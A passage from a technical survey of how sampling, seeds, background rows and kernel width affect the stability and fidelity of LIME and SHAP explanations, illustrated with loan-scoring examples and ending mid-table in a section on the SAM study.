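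The completeness check can miss errors that cancel. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$, with both features going from 0 to 1, the exact attributions are 1 and −1, and the output doesn't change. Ten steps give 1.1 and −1.1, which also add up to zero, so the check passes even though each attribution is off by 10%. A user can catch this by doubling the number of steps and comparing the attributions one by one. Completeness also holds for every baseline, so the check can't help a user choose one.

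Kernel SHAP's attributions also add up to the right total, but with this method a correct total isn't evidence that the individual attributions are accurate. The regression gives a very large weight to the two combinations that determine the total, the one with no features and the one with all of them. The total is therefore correct even when the program has sampled too few combinations to divide it accurately among the features.

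### S-LIME: testing whether the order would repeat

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) proposed S-LIME, a version of LIME that increases the number of invented points until a repeat run is likely to choose the same features. LIME often builds its linear function one feature at a time. At each step, it computes the residual, the part of the model's output that the function doesn't yet reproduce, and adds the feature most correlated with it. When two features have similar correlations, a new set of random points can change which one is added.

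S-LIME adds a test at each stage:

1. Draw $n$ points around the input and run the model on them.
2. Find the two remaining features most correlated with the residual, with correlations $\hat{c}_1$ and $\hat{c}_2$.
3. Estimate $s$, the standard deviation of the difference between them per point, and check whether

$$\hat{c}_1 - \hat{c}_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2 s^2}{n}}$$

4. If so, add the leading feature and return to step 2 until the explanation has the number of features the user wants.
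5. If not, calculate how many points would make the observed lead large enough, draw that many and start again.
6. If the required number exceeds a cap, $n_{\max}$, use $n_{\max}$ points and go through the stages one last time without testing.

$Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 if the user accepts a 5% risk that a rerun would reverse the order. The square root includes a factor of 2 because both the current run and the rerun contain random error.

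With the earlier numbers, a lead of 0.1 at $n = 100$ fails this test because the threshold is 0.116. The program would need 136 points. A lead of 0.01 would need about 13,500, above the cap of 10,000 that Zhou and colleagues used in their smaller experiments.

"S-LIME: Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation" reports 20 runs each of LIME and S-LIME on the same inputs and compares the selected features by the Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. For one case in a breast cancer dataset, the index rose from 0.61 with LIME to 1 with S-LIME for the leading feature, and from 0.59 to 0.85 for the top five. The improvement was greater for a network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours, where the index for the leading feature rose from 0.37 to 1 on one patient and from 0.31 to 1 on another. But LIME had 1,000 points in these comparisons,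 while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the cancer data and 100,000 for sepsis. The results therefore show that S-LIME's rule for adding points adds them where they are needed, but not that it beats ordinary LIME with an equally large sample.

The test assumes the correlations are roughly normal, which is reasonable with a thousand points. It compares only the top two candidates, so it can overlook a third close behind. Zhou and colleagues describe a correction for this, but didn't use it because they saw no loss of performance without it.

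Repeated testing is a more serious problem because, when two features are exactly tied, each restart adds another chance of finding a clear leader by accident. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, warn that sampling until a standard test succeeds raises the error rate above the stated level. For SHAP, they use a sequential test that remains valid however often the program checks. For S-LIME, they divide the permitted error rate by the number of features to be selected. In their experiments on five datasets, this adjusted version of S-LIME made errors in at most 8% of runs on any input when the permitted rate was 20%, and at most 6% when it was 10%. However, on two datasets it could not verify a top five for every input.

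S-LIME deals only with sampling error. If the user picks an unsuitable kernel width, S-LIME will give consistent explanations of the model's behavior over an unsuitable neighborhood.

### Estimating how many samples remain

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, set a target for the precision of the attributions instead of their order. They developed Bayesian versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP, which give each attribution a credible interval, a range that contains the exact value with a stated probability. From a small initial sample, they then estimate how many more points would make the intervals narrow enough. They call this number perturbations-to-go:

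$$G = \frac{4\,s_S^2}{\bar{\pi}_S\,(W/z)^2} - S$$

The user starts with $S$ points and fits the weighted linear function. $s_S^2$ is the function's weighted average squared error on those points, and $\bar{\pi}_S$ is their average weight. A narrow kernel makes $\bar{\pi}_S$ smaller and so raises $G$. $W$ is the precision the user wants, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% intervals. Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the interval, but in the formula it is half the width, measured from the attribution to either end.

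Suppose 200 initial points give a squared error of 0.01 and an average weight of 0.5. The user then needs 568 more points to know each attribution to within 0.02, or 2,873 more to know it to within 0.01. The user can check whether that many points are feasible before running them.

The derivation assumes that each feature is either present or absent with equal probability, which gives a variance of ¼ and hence the 4. It also assumes that the squared error in the initial sample is typical of later points, that the sample is large enough for a normal approximation, and that all attributions are about equally uncertain.

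These assumptions seem to hold fairly well. Slack and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 100 points and checked how often they contained the attributions from 10,000 points. Across tables and images, they did so 91% to 97% of the time for LIME and 88% to 98% for SHAP. This test needs no correct explanation because it compares the intervals with the quantity they estimate. On images of the digit 4, drawing the estimated number of points also produced intervals close to the requested width.

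The number of samples needed varied between images, from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest precision tested and from 200 to 20,000 at stricter ones. A fixed default will therefore waste computation on some inputs and leave large errors on others.

The order of the attributions can be uncertain even when each one is precise. If two attributions differ by 0.01 and the user knows each to within 0.02, the formula is satisfied but either feature could be ahead. A narrow interval also doesn't mean that a linear function describes the model well. Slack and colleagues prove that the uncertainty about the attributions goes to zero as the sample grows, while the mismatch between a curved model and the linear function remains.

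For SHAP, Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, suggest a rule that adapts to the scale of the explanation. The program stops when

$$\frac{\max_j \text{sd}(\hat\phi_j)}{\max_j \hat\phi_j - \min_j \hat\phi_j} < t$$

where $\text{sd}(\hat\phi_j)$ is the estimated standard error of feature $j$'s attribution and $t$ might be 0.01. If the attributions run from −10 to 5 points, the largest standard error must be below 0.15. That is plenty to separate −5 from −3, but not −5 from −4.9.

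Jullum and colleagues' software uses a version of this rule, adding combinations in rounds, and returns a standard deviation with every attribution. When it explains several inputs at once, it applies the threshold to the median input, so up to half of the explanations may be less precise than the user requested. The standard deviations also cover only the error from sampling combinations, not the error from using background rows to estimate the model's average output for each combination.

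### Five runs on the same input

Hwang and colleagues measured how much SHAP explanations vary at the sample sizes people use in practice. They explained the same trained model's prediction for each input five times, using a new set of 100 background rows and up to 1,024 combinations of features each time. They compared all ten pairs of runs. The results below are for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, with background rows drawn at random.

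| Dataset | Features | Inputs explained | Pairs of runs with different top threes | Pairs with different leading features | Inputs whose leading feature changed at least once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 9,192 | 24% | – | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

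On the first two datasets, the leading feature usually stayed the same, and most changes were among lower-ranked features. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious missed payments, two-thirds of borrowers had a different leading feature in at least one of the five runs. With ten features, there are only 1,024 combinations, so the choice of background rows should account for nearly all of this variation.

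The $\ell_2$ distance between two explanations, a common measure of stability, can stay small even when the top-ranked feature changes. It is the square root of the summed squared differences between their attributions. If the top two features have attributions of 0.050 and 0.048 in one run and swap values in the next, while the other attributions stay the same, the distance is under 0.003.

To decide which distances count as large, Hwang and colleagues compared them with two randomised reference models. For rankings they used the Mallows model, which generates pairs of rankings by shuffling a common one. For $\ell_2$ distance they used a Dirichlet model, which divides a fixed total $T$ among the $d$ features at random, with a share $\rho$ going on average to a leading group of $r$ features. Two explanations generated this way have an expected squared distance of

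$$\frac{2\,(1 - C)\,T^2}{1 + \kappa}$$

where $C = \rho^2/r + (1-\rho)^2/(d-r)$ measures how unevenly the total is divided on average, and a higher $\kappa$ means less variation. They tried a range of parameter values and took the smallest resulting distance as the threshold. The share of pairs above the $\ell_2$ threshold rounded to 0% on every dataset, while the share above the top-three threshold was the 24% to 49% in the table.

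This contrast partly reflects the thresholds. Replacing one feature in the top three was enough to exceed the ranking threshold, so the Mallows model made no real difference there. The $\ell_2$ threshold was much harder to reach. For Give Me Some Credit, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.125 (with $T = 0.4$, $r = 3$, $\rho = 0.8$ and $\kappa = 15$), but explanations from 100 random rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from the explanation from all the training rows. The raw changes in the top three and the leading feature are better evidence because they don't depend on a reference model.

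Hwang and colleagues looked for conditions in which the problem would go away:

- Choosing the rows more cleverly helped only somewhat. A method called CTE, which picks 100 rows that together resemble the whole training set, cut the share of pairs with different leading features on Give Me Some Credit from 42.9% to 32.0%, but slightly raised it on German Credit and Diabetes.
- Confident predictions were not reliably safer. Explanations generally varied more when the predicted probability was near 50%, but on Give Me Some Credit the reverse held for several types of model.
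- Conditional filling on the diabetes data reduced the changes without removing them. Averaged over two models, the top three matched in 83.9% of pairs, compared with 77.0% for marginal filling.
- A heart dataset with 278 features was worse. The top three differed in about 80% of pairs, though here the program also sampled only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

They also retrained the models with different seeds. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did, and on the two large ones it changed them less. Because retraining produces a different model, these changes aren't errors in the explanation of the original model.

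### More rows, and what they cost

Since the variation is mostly sampling error, larger samples should reduce it. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background rows from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of pairs with different top threes from 49% to 19%. On the diabetes data, the program could use all 313 training rows and all 256 combinations, and the disagreement fell to zero.

On German Credit, the top three features still differed in 9% to 13% of pairs for the two neural networks, even with all 790 training rows. The program was still sampling only 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations of the 16 features. A user who increases only the number of rows or only the number of sampled combinations will eventually be left with the error from the other.

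One configuration on Give Me Some Credit, with 9,000 borrowers and 100 rows, took about 24 hours on a single data-centre GPU, or about ten seconds per explanation. Five runs take five times as long, which is a lot for a study of thousands of borrowers, but a lender writing to one refused applicant could do them in under a minute. If the time grows in proportion to the rows, one run would take about two and a half minutes with 1,600 rows and about an hour with all 36,000 training rows. When a decision matters to someone, it is hard to justify using only 100 rows to save computing time.

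### Stable explanations of the wrong quantity

A cheaper way to get repeatable explanations is to use k-means cluster centres as the background. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the differences between runs. They then compared the explanations with ones made from the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three differed from the full-background version in 89% of comparisons with k-means, 16% with CTE and 6% with random rows. Across all types of model, the figure for k-means was between 78% and 90%. (The decision tree is the cleanest case, because some of the neural-network runs they compared disagreed slightly about the model's own output.)

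For example, if the model is $f(x) = x^2$ and two background rows have values of 0 and 2, the average output is 2. Replacing both rows with their centre, 1, gives an output of 1. Rerunning can't reveal this error because every run repeats it.

Hwang and colleagues are right in principle that k-means has a different target quantity, so a difference from the full-background explanation isn't necessarily an error. But people usually choose k-means to save time and still want the explanation they would get from the whole training set, so for them the difference is an error. They would do better to use random rows, accept the visible variation, and reduce it by sampling more rows.

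### When the budget cannot separate two features

Some gaps are too small to resolve with any reasonable number of samples. S-LIME handles this badly, because once it reaches its cap it returns a ranked list that looks the same as one that passed every test. The SHAP programs by Goldwasser and Hooker return the attributions with the message "Failed to verify". Such failures are common. Goldwasser and Hooker checked existing SHAP rankings for a neural network on German Credit, and for more than a quarter of inputs they could not verify even the top feature at the 5% level.

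In that case, the honest result is a tie. A lender can say that income and debt counted about equally, and give both attributions with their margins of error. If the gap is a hundredth of a point on a scale where the pass mark is 50, the applicant loses nothing by not knowing which came first. Users have to judge how precise an explanation must be for its purpose, but even if they disagree, their estimates approach the same values as they draw more samples. A tie is more awkward when it falls between the fourth and fifth reasons in a notice limited to four. The lender then has to draw more samples or name both.

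Hwang and colleagues give a sample report for Alice, the refused borrower in their opening example. The model put her probability of being a bad risk at 0.94. Rerunning SHAP replaced all three of the leading features given earlier with her savings, checking account and credit history. Over five runs, the features came out like this:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Ranks | Runs in the top three |
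| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

Under their rule of thumb, a reason is stable if the feature makes the top three in at least four of the five runs. None of Alice's features did, so a lender with only these runs shouldn't tell her that any one of them was the main reason. Her case is unusual, though, because the median applicant in the same dataset had three stable reasons.

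### Fixing the random seed

Many users deal with the variation by fixing the random seed. This is useful for reproducing a result or finding a bug, but it doesn't reduce the error. With 100 samples and a gap of 0.01 in the earlier example, 42% of seeds put the two features in the wrong order. A user who fixes one of those seeds will get the wrong order on every run, with nothing to suggest a problem. (Someone could also try several seeds and keep the most convenient one.)

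A fixed seed can also repeat the same sampling error in every explanation. If the lender uses the same 100 background rows for every applicant, and those rows happen to have unusually low debts, debt will look worse than it should in every explanation. If the score adds up separate points for each feature, the error in the debt attribution is identical for every applicant, so averaging over thousands of applicants would not reduce it.

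Setting a seed doesn't always make results repeatable. Hwang and colleagues found that, in their setup, Kernel SHAP's seed for sampling combinations had no effect when the program used only some of the combinations, so two runs with the same seed could still differ.

Running the explainer several times with different seeds is more informative than running it once with a larger sample. When SHAP uses every combination of features, the average of five explanations with 100 separate background rows each is identical to one explanation with all 500 rows. The five runs take about the same computation as the single large one, and dividing their standard deviation by the square root of five gives a standard error for the average.

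## Choosing a kernel width: fidelity against stability

Drawing more samples makes LIME's coefficients settle, but the kernel width determines where they settle. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, trained a model on German credit data, ran LIME on the fifth of applicants they had held out, then halved the width and ran it again. One coefficient in five changed sign, so a feature that had counted against an applicant now counted in their favour, or the reverse. (Random variation between runs may account for some of these changes.)

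The best-known proposal for choosing a width treats the choice as a trade-off. A narrow kernel should fit the model more closely, and a wide one should give coefficients that change less from run to run.

### Why narrow kernels fit better and repeat worse

A smooth curve looks almost straight over a short enough distance. If a straight line touches the curve at the explained input $x$, its error at distance $u$ is about

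$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|f''(x)|\,u^2$$

where $f''$ measures how sharply the curve bends. Halving the distance divides the error by four, so fidelity should improve as the neighbourhood shrinks.

The random error in a coefficient is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{r}{s\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Here $r$ is the typical gap between the line and the model, $s$ is the spread of the weighted points along the feature, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of points that still carry much weight. A narrower kernel makes $s$ smaller, and bunched points determine a slope poorly. This is why Visani and colleagues expect wide kernels to be more stable.

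Their argument leaves out $r$, which also shrinks as the kernel narrows. On a smooth model with $d$ features, $r$ scales as $s^2$ and $n_{\text{eff}}$ as $s^d$, so the random error scales as $s^{1-d/2}$. With one feature, halving a narrow kernel makes the coefficient slightly more precise. With ten features, it makes the error 16 times larger because the effective number of points falls by a factor of about a thousand. Near a sudden jump in the output, as in a decision tree, $r$ doesn't shrink, and narrow kernels are noisy with any number of features. Most models people want to explain therefore do have this trade-off, largely because narrow kernels leave too few points.

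### How many samples a narrow kernel needs

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows how the number of samples LIME needs to explain an image depends on the kernel width. LIME divides the image into patches, and each sample hides a random selection of them. A sample with $k$ hidden patches has a weight of $e^{-k/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the width. At LIME's default width for images, 0.25, hiding one patch reduces the weight to about $10^{-7}$, and hiding ten reduces it to about $10^{-70}$. With 20 patches, only about two samples in 100,000 hide fewer than two, so almost every sample has negligible weight and the ridge penalty dominates the fit.

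Tan and colleagues prove that the coefficients are within $\epsilon$ of their target quantity with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of samples is of the order of

$$\frac{d^9\, 2^{8d}\, e^{8/\sigma^2}}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{4d}{\delta}$$

They also propose fixing this by building the weights into the sampling. The program then draws mostly samples with few hidden patches and counts them all equally. The target quantity stays the same, but the factor that depends on the width falls to $e^{4/\sigma^2}$.

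| Width $\sigma$ | Factor with LIME's sampling | Factor with sampling from the neighbourhood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 8 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10⁶ |
| 0.25 | 4 × 10⁵⁵ | 6 × 10²⁷ |

These sample sizes guarantee the result but are much larger than necessary in practice. On 100 photographs, sampling from the neighbourhood gave stable explanations at a width of 0.25 with 200 to 400 samples. Ordinary LIME was still unstable with over 2,000, with a Jaccard index of about 0.4 between the top 20 patches from different seeds. The bound is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of the effect than its size.

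Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, also sample from the neighbourhood, but they require only that the linear function fit nearly as well as the best one available, which is less strict than requiring precise coefficients. The number of samples needed to guarantee such a fit is the same for every width, provided the program finds the function that fits its sample best.

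In practice, LIME's fit can also get worse as the kernel narrows. Tan and colleagues measured an R² near zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) ran LIME on a model of wine data with a width of 0.1, and every coefficient came out as zero because nearly all the weight was on the explained input itself, which left nothing to fit a slope to. Their own method, *s-LIME* (different from the S-LIME of the previous section), also samples from the neighbourhood directly, and its fits generally improved as the neighbourhood shrank. The exception was models built from decision trees. Their output is flat almost everywhere, so a narrow enough neighbourhood gives slopes of zero however good the sampling is.

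### OptiLIME

OptiLIME, by Visani and colleagues, automates the trade-off. It measures fidelity by R² and stability by two indices that compare repeated runs of LIME on the same person. An earlier paper, *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020), introduced the indices and tested them on credit-risk data.

The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the share of selected features that two runs have in common, averaged over all pairs of runs. Suppose three runs each select three features. The first and third select income, debt and savings, and the second selects income, debt and age. The first and third runs have all three features in common, and each has two of three in common with the second, so the VSI is the average of 1, 2/3 and 2/3, or 78%.

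The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) puts a confidence interval around each coefficient and counts how often the intervals from two runs overlap. The formula for these intervals comes from ordinary regression, where the data contain random noise. It divides by the total number of sampled points, including those with almost no weight. If 900 of 1,000 points have negligible weight, the intervals are about three times too narrow and will often fail to overlap. A low CSI at a narrow width may therefore partly reflect a fault in the index.

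OptiLIME then chooses a width as follows:

1. The user sets a target $\tilde{R}^2$ for the fit.
2. The program runs LIME at several random widths and records R² for each.
3. It gives each width a score $l$, which is highest where R² equals the target:

$$l = \begin{cases} R^2 & \text{if } R^2 \le \tilde{R}^2 \\ 2\tilde{R}^2 - R^2 & \text{if } R^2 > \tilde{R}^2 \end{cases}$$

4. It tries more widths by Bayesian optimisation and returns the one with the highest score.

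With a target R² of 0.9, an R² of 0.95 scores 0.85 and an R² of 0.80 scores 0.80. The score doesn't include stability. Visani and colleagues assume that R² falls and stability rises as the kernel widens, so the width at which R² equals the target is the widest, and therefore the most stable, of those that meet it.

They checked this assumption on the curve $x\sin(x) + 10$ for $x$ between 0 and 10. They fitted a degree-five polynomial to 20 points on the curve and treated the polynomial as the model. At all 20 points, R² fell steadily and the CSI rose as the width increased. For the point they show in detail, the search returned a width of about 0.3. The test is good evidence for the fall in R². The rise in the CSI is harder to interpret, because with one feature and a smooth curve the coefficient should not become noisier as the kernel narrows.

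They also explained the predicted risk of death for two patients from NHANES, the medical dataset described earlier, again with a target of 0.9. They called this target "reasonable" and gave no further argument for it.

| | Unit 100 | Unit 7207 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 65 | 49 |
| Effect of one more year of age on the risk | +3.56 | +0.79 |
| Kernel width chosen | Wider | Narrower |
| Stability | Higher | Lower |
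| Search time on a laptop | 123 s | 147 s |

Visani and colleagues suggest that the model is more curved around the younger patient, so the search had to use a smaller neighbourhood. A user who wants a more stable explanation for that patient can lower the target, but the explanation will then average over more of the curve.

### What the target rewards

R² in OptiLIME must weight the sampled points by the kernel being tuned. Otherwise a narrow kernel would score badly, since a line that follows a wavy curve at one point is usually far from it elsewhere. Each width is therefore scored on its own neighbourhood, so an R² of 0.95 at width 0.1 and an R² of 0.85 at width 1 don't show that 0.1 is the better width. Scoring every width on one fixed neighbourhood wouldn't help either, because the width matching that neighbourhood would always score best, as with infidelity.

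R² also depends on how steep the model is. For $f(x) = x^2$ and a neighbourhood of normally distributed points with standard deviation $s$, the best line has

$$R^2 = \frac{2x^2}{2x^2 + s^2}$$

A target of 0.9 gives $s = 0.47$ at $x = 1$ and $s = 0.047$ at $x = 0.1$. The curve bends equally at both points, so for any given $s$ the line has the same error at both. The second neighbourhood is ten times narrower only because the curve is flatter there, which leaves less variation for the line to reproduce. At $x = 0$, no width reaches the target. At $x = 1$, lowering the target from 0.95 to 0.8 more than doubles $s$, from 0.32 to 0.71.

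*Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) shows the same pattern when it applies OptiLIME's method at 11 evenly spaced points on the $x\sin(x) + 10$ example. The chosen widths range from 0.01 to 0.285. The four narrowest are at $x = 0$, 2, 5 and 8, the points closest to where the curve is flat. A person whose prediction lies near a peak or a trough would therefore get an explanation of a tiny region, even if they had no interest in changes that small.

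Using different widths also makes it hard to compare explanations between people. For the function in the earlier SmoothGrad example, $f(x) = x^3$, a linear fit at $x = 1$ has a slope of 3.03 in a narrow neighbourhood and 6 in a wide one, so two people at the same point on the curve could get different slopes. The two NHANES patients differ in age, but their explanations also use different widths, so the gap between 3.56 and 0.79 may be partly due to the widths. An auditor who wants to compare the patients should rerun LIME on both at a common width.

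There is even less reason to give up fidelity for stability, because an uninformative explanation can be perfectly stable. As the kernel widens, LIME approaches a single straight line fitted to all the sampled points. With a very narrow kernel, the ridge penalty can set every coefficient to zero on every run. More importantly, instability at a fixed width is sampling error, which more or better-placed samples can reduce without changing the neighborhood being explained.

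Stadler and colleagues ran LIME 100 times at $x = 5$, with a width of 0.01 and ten sampled points, and its line had an average correlation of 0.39 with the model. When they kept the width the same but placed the ten points by a statistical design, the average rose to 0.96, so the difference came from how the points were chosen. With one feature, the correlation between a line and the model depends only on whether the line slopes up or down, so LIME must have got the direction wrong in about 30% of the runs with sampled points.

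Some evidence supports using R² as a guide. Gaudel and colleagues tested several widths on time-series models simple enough that they could see which parts of the input each model used. The widths with the highest R² also gave the explanations that best matched those parts, so a very low R² is a bad sign. But the test covers only which features an explanation picks out, and several widths can pick out the same features and give them different coefficients.

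No other rule has replaced OptiLIME's. *Green LIME* says the choice of width is still under discussion, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still lists it among LIME's difficulties. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* uses a width of 0.1 with 200 samples "to preserve locality", which justifies a small width but not 0.1 in particular. *BayLIME* (2020) says the best available strategy is to try several widths and see whether the explanations make sense, but warns that this invites bias.

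### Choosing the width from the question

A user could instead choose the width based on the size of the changes they care about. Koriche and colleagues treat the width as something the user supplies to specify how local the explanation should be. In their paper on the stability indices, Visani and colleagues give the example of a borrower who asks how many points they would gain by earning €5,000 more a year. They warn that LIME can answer only for small changes, and the width determines what counts as small.

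Suppose a lender's score gives 0.2 points per thousand dollars of income up to $33,000, 2 points per thousand from there to $45,000, and no further points above that. An applicant earns $30,000 and could realistically earn $5,000 more, which would add 4.6 points to the score. The table gives the slope of the best-fitting line for three neighbourhoods of normally distributed incomes.

| Standard deviation of incomes | Points per extra $1,000 | Predicted gain from $5,000 more |
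| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| $5,000 | 0.69 | 3.5 |
| $20,000 | 0.54 | 2.7 |

The narrowest neighbourhood fits almost perfectly but predicts worst for this applicant, because it hardly reaches the part of the curve where income starts to matter. The neighbourhood that matches the question predicts best of the three, but it still falls short because it gives as much weight to losing income as to gaining it.

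At its default kernel width, LIME describes how the model behaves across a wide range of applicants, which few applicants would ask about. With ten features, the default is 2.37, in units of each feature's standard deviation. If incomes in the data have a standard deviation of $20,000 and LIME samples around the applicant, the sampled incomes still have a standard deviation of about $17,000 after weighting. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) similarly argues that the default can't be considered truly local, because it is above 1 for any model with two or more features.

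When the applicant asks about a single change, running the model with that change is better than using LIME. The lender can set income to $35,000 and report the exact gain of 4.6 points. A linear explanation is more useful to someone who wants a summary of many modest changes before deciding which to pursue.

A loan applicant could probably change some features more than others. They might add $5,000 to their income and $1,000 to their savings, but they can't change their age. LIME's single kernel width treats a change of one standard deviation in any feature as the same distance. The user could rescale each feature by how much it can realistically change, but that adds a setting for each one, and a lender and an applicant might disagree about what is realistic.

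LIME's usual sampling also wastes most of its points when the neighbourhood is narrow. In the example with ten features, restricting every feature to a quarter of its standard deviation would leave about one useful point in every 38,000 sampled. Once the user has fixed the neighbourhood, the program can sample from it directly, as Tan and colleagues do. They suggest choosing the sampling distribution to suit the radius the user cares about, but found that fidelity was highest at radii larger than the distribution's standard deviation. This is expected, because a point that differs from the original by $s$ in each of $d$ features is $s\sqrt{d}$ away from it.

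When the applicant's question determines the kernel width, R² can be used to check the explanation. A low R² means no single slope describes the model well over the range the applicant asked about. The lender should then say so or show the applicant the curve. Narrowing the kernel until the fit improves would explain the effect of smaller changes than the applicant asked about.

### Testing the advice an explanation gives

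People who want to change a decision can use a more direct test. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi, 2021) presents LEAF, a program that measures the quality of LIME and SHAP explanations. One of its measures, prescriptivity, treats the explanation as advice. LEAF finds the smallest change to the input that would bring the linear function to the border between two decisions, applies that change and runs the model. The score is 1 if the model's output is also on the border, and it falls as the output gets further from the border.

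In one example, a model gave a 49-year-old woman who smoked a heart-risk score of 0.81, above the 0.5 cutoff. Changing three features based on a SHAP explanation lowered the score to 0.49. The researchers picked this case because the advice worked well, but the advice also required her systolic blood pressure to fall from 235 to 125.5. A good score therefore doesn't mean a person could follow the advice.

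Fidelity and prescriptivity can favour different explanations. For one person in a dataset on caffeine use, LIME's fidelity was 0.76 and SHAP's was 0.38, but SHAP's explanation was a better guide to changing the prediction. Amparore and colleagues acknowledge that their fidelity measure may favour LIME, a bias that many quality scores share.

They then explained predictions for 100 people, 50 times each, for six types of model. Advice based on LIME's explanations was reliable for linear and logistic models, provided the explanations included enough features. It was poor for neural networks, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour models, which are harder to understand without an explainer. LIME was also less stable on models other than linear and logistic ones, even with its wide default kernel.

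They kept LIME's default width throughout, so their results don't show whether another width would have given better advice. A user could find out by running LIME at several widths, running the model on the changes each width suggests, and keeping the width whose changes come closest to the border. Unlike OptiLIME's R², this distance compares every width with the model's output at the same border. However, it tests each explanation at only one point, so a width could do well by luck, and it only helps someone who wants to know what to change.

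## Testing an explanation across many settings

A user with several reasonable baselines or kernel widths doesn't have to pick one. They can run the explainer with all of them and report only what every run agrees on. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis. It requires no correct explanation, because it compares explanations only with each other. The procedure has four steps:

1. State the purpose: who will read the explanation, and what they want to know.
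2. List the defensible set, with a reason for including each member.
3. Run the explainer with every combination of settings in the set, or with a random sample of combinations if there are too many.
4. Report which signs, leading features and ranks stay the same.

The written reasons keep arbitrary values out of the set. For a US refusal notice, a lender can include the average applicant because the commentary on Regulation B names that comparison, but it has no such reason to include an applicant with no income and no savings. Settings that only control error don't belong in the set either, since nobody has a reason to prefer a less accurate answer. Raising the number of samples until reruns agree, before varying the other settings, keeps random error from being mistaken for an effect of those settings.

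Five settings with three options each give 243 combinations. If income ranks first in every one of 60 combinations chosen at random, the user can be 95% confident that it ranks first in at least 95% of all 243.

The user also has to decide how many features to report, and shorter lists are easier to reproduce. When Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on German Credit, two runs named a different top two 14% of the time and a different top five 46% of the time. (These figures average over four ways of choosing the background rows.)

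### Moving the baseline gradually

In the earlier loan example, where savings count double, the refused applicant (income 40, savings 10) has two defensible baselines: the average applicant (70 and 15) and the average applicant just above the cutoff (45 and 20). A lender can also check the points between them by moving the baseline a fraction $t$ of the way from the first to the second:

$$b(t) = (70 - 25t,\; 15 + 5t)$$

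The attributions become

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = -30 + 25t, \qquad \phi_{\text{savings}} = -10 - 10t$$

| $t$ | Baseline's income and savings | Attribution to income | Attribution to savings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70 and 15 | −30 | −10 |
| 0.25 | 63.75 and 16.25 | −23.75 | −12.5 |
| 0.5 | 57.5 and 17.5 | −17.5 | −15 |
| 4/7 | 55.7 and 17.9 | −15.7 | −15.7 |
| 0.75 | 51.25 and 18.75 | −11.25 | −17.5 |
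| 1 | 45 and 20 | −5 | −20 |

Both attributions stay negative throughout, but the leading reason changes from income to savings at $t = 4/7$. Neither baseline is close to that point. The near-cutoff baseline would have to move three-sevenths of the way back towards the average applicant before income became the leading reason, so a slightly different definition of "just above the cutoff" probably wouldn't change which reason leads.

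Because this score is linear, an attribution with the same sign at both ends of the range keeps that sign in between. With a nonlinear model, an attribution could be negative at both ends and positive in the middle, so the lender would also have to test intermediate points.

The lender could then write: "Your income and your savings both lowered your score. Income lowered it more when we compared you with all applicants, but savings lowered it more when we compared you with applicants who only just passed." It could add that income lowered the score by 5 to 30 points and savings by 10 to 20. Readers could easily misread those ranges, because the comparison that gives the low figure for income gives the high figure for savings.

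Other applicants would get stronger or weaker statements from the same two baselines:

| Applicant's income and savings | Attributions against the average applicant | Attributions against the near-cutoff group | What holds for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 and 10 | −30 and −10 | −5 and −20 | Both lowered the score |
| 20 and 10 | −50 and −10 | −25 and −20 | Both lowered it, income more |
| 50 and 10 | −20 and −10 | +5 and −20 | Savings lowered it |

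The lender can tell the applicant who earns 20 that income was the main reason, without naming a comparison group. For the applicant who earns 50, even whether income counted for or against them depends on the comparison group. The lender therefore has to repeat the analysis for each applicant.

### The SAM study

Early systematic evidence on how much settings matter comes from image classifiers. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested seven explainers on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. Four use gradients: the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The other three alter parts of the image: a sliding patch that blanks out one square at a time, LIME, and Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for the smallest area whose blurring removes the prediction. The classifiers were GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a "robust" version of each, trained to ignore small changes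 to pixels.

They mostly changed one setting at a time and compared the new heatmap with the one from a reference value, usually the default:

| Explainer | Setting | Values |
| --- | --- | --- |
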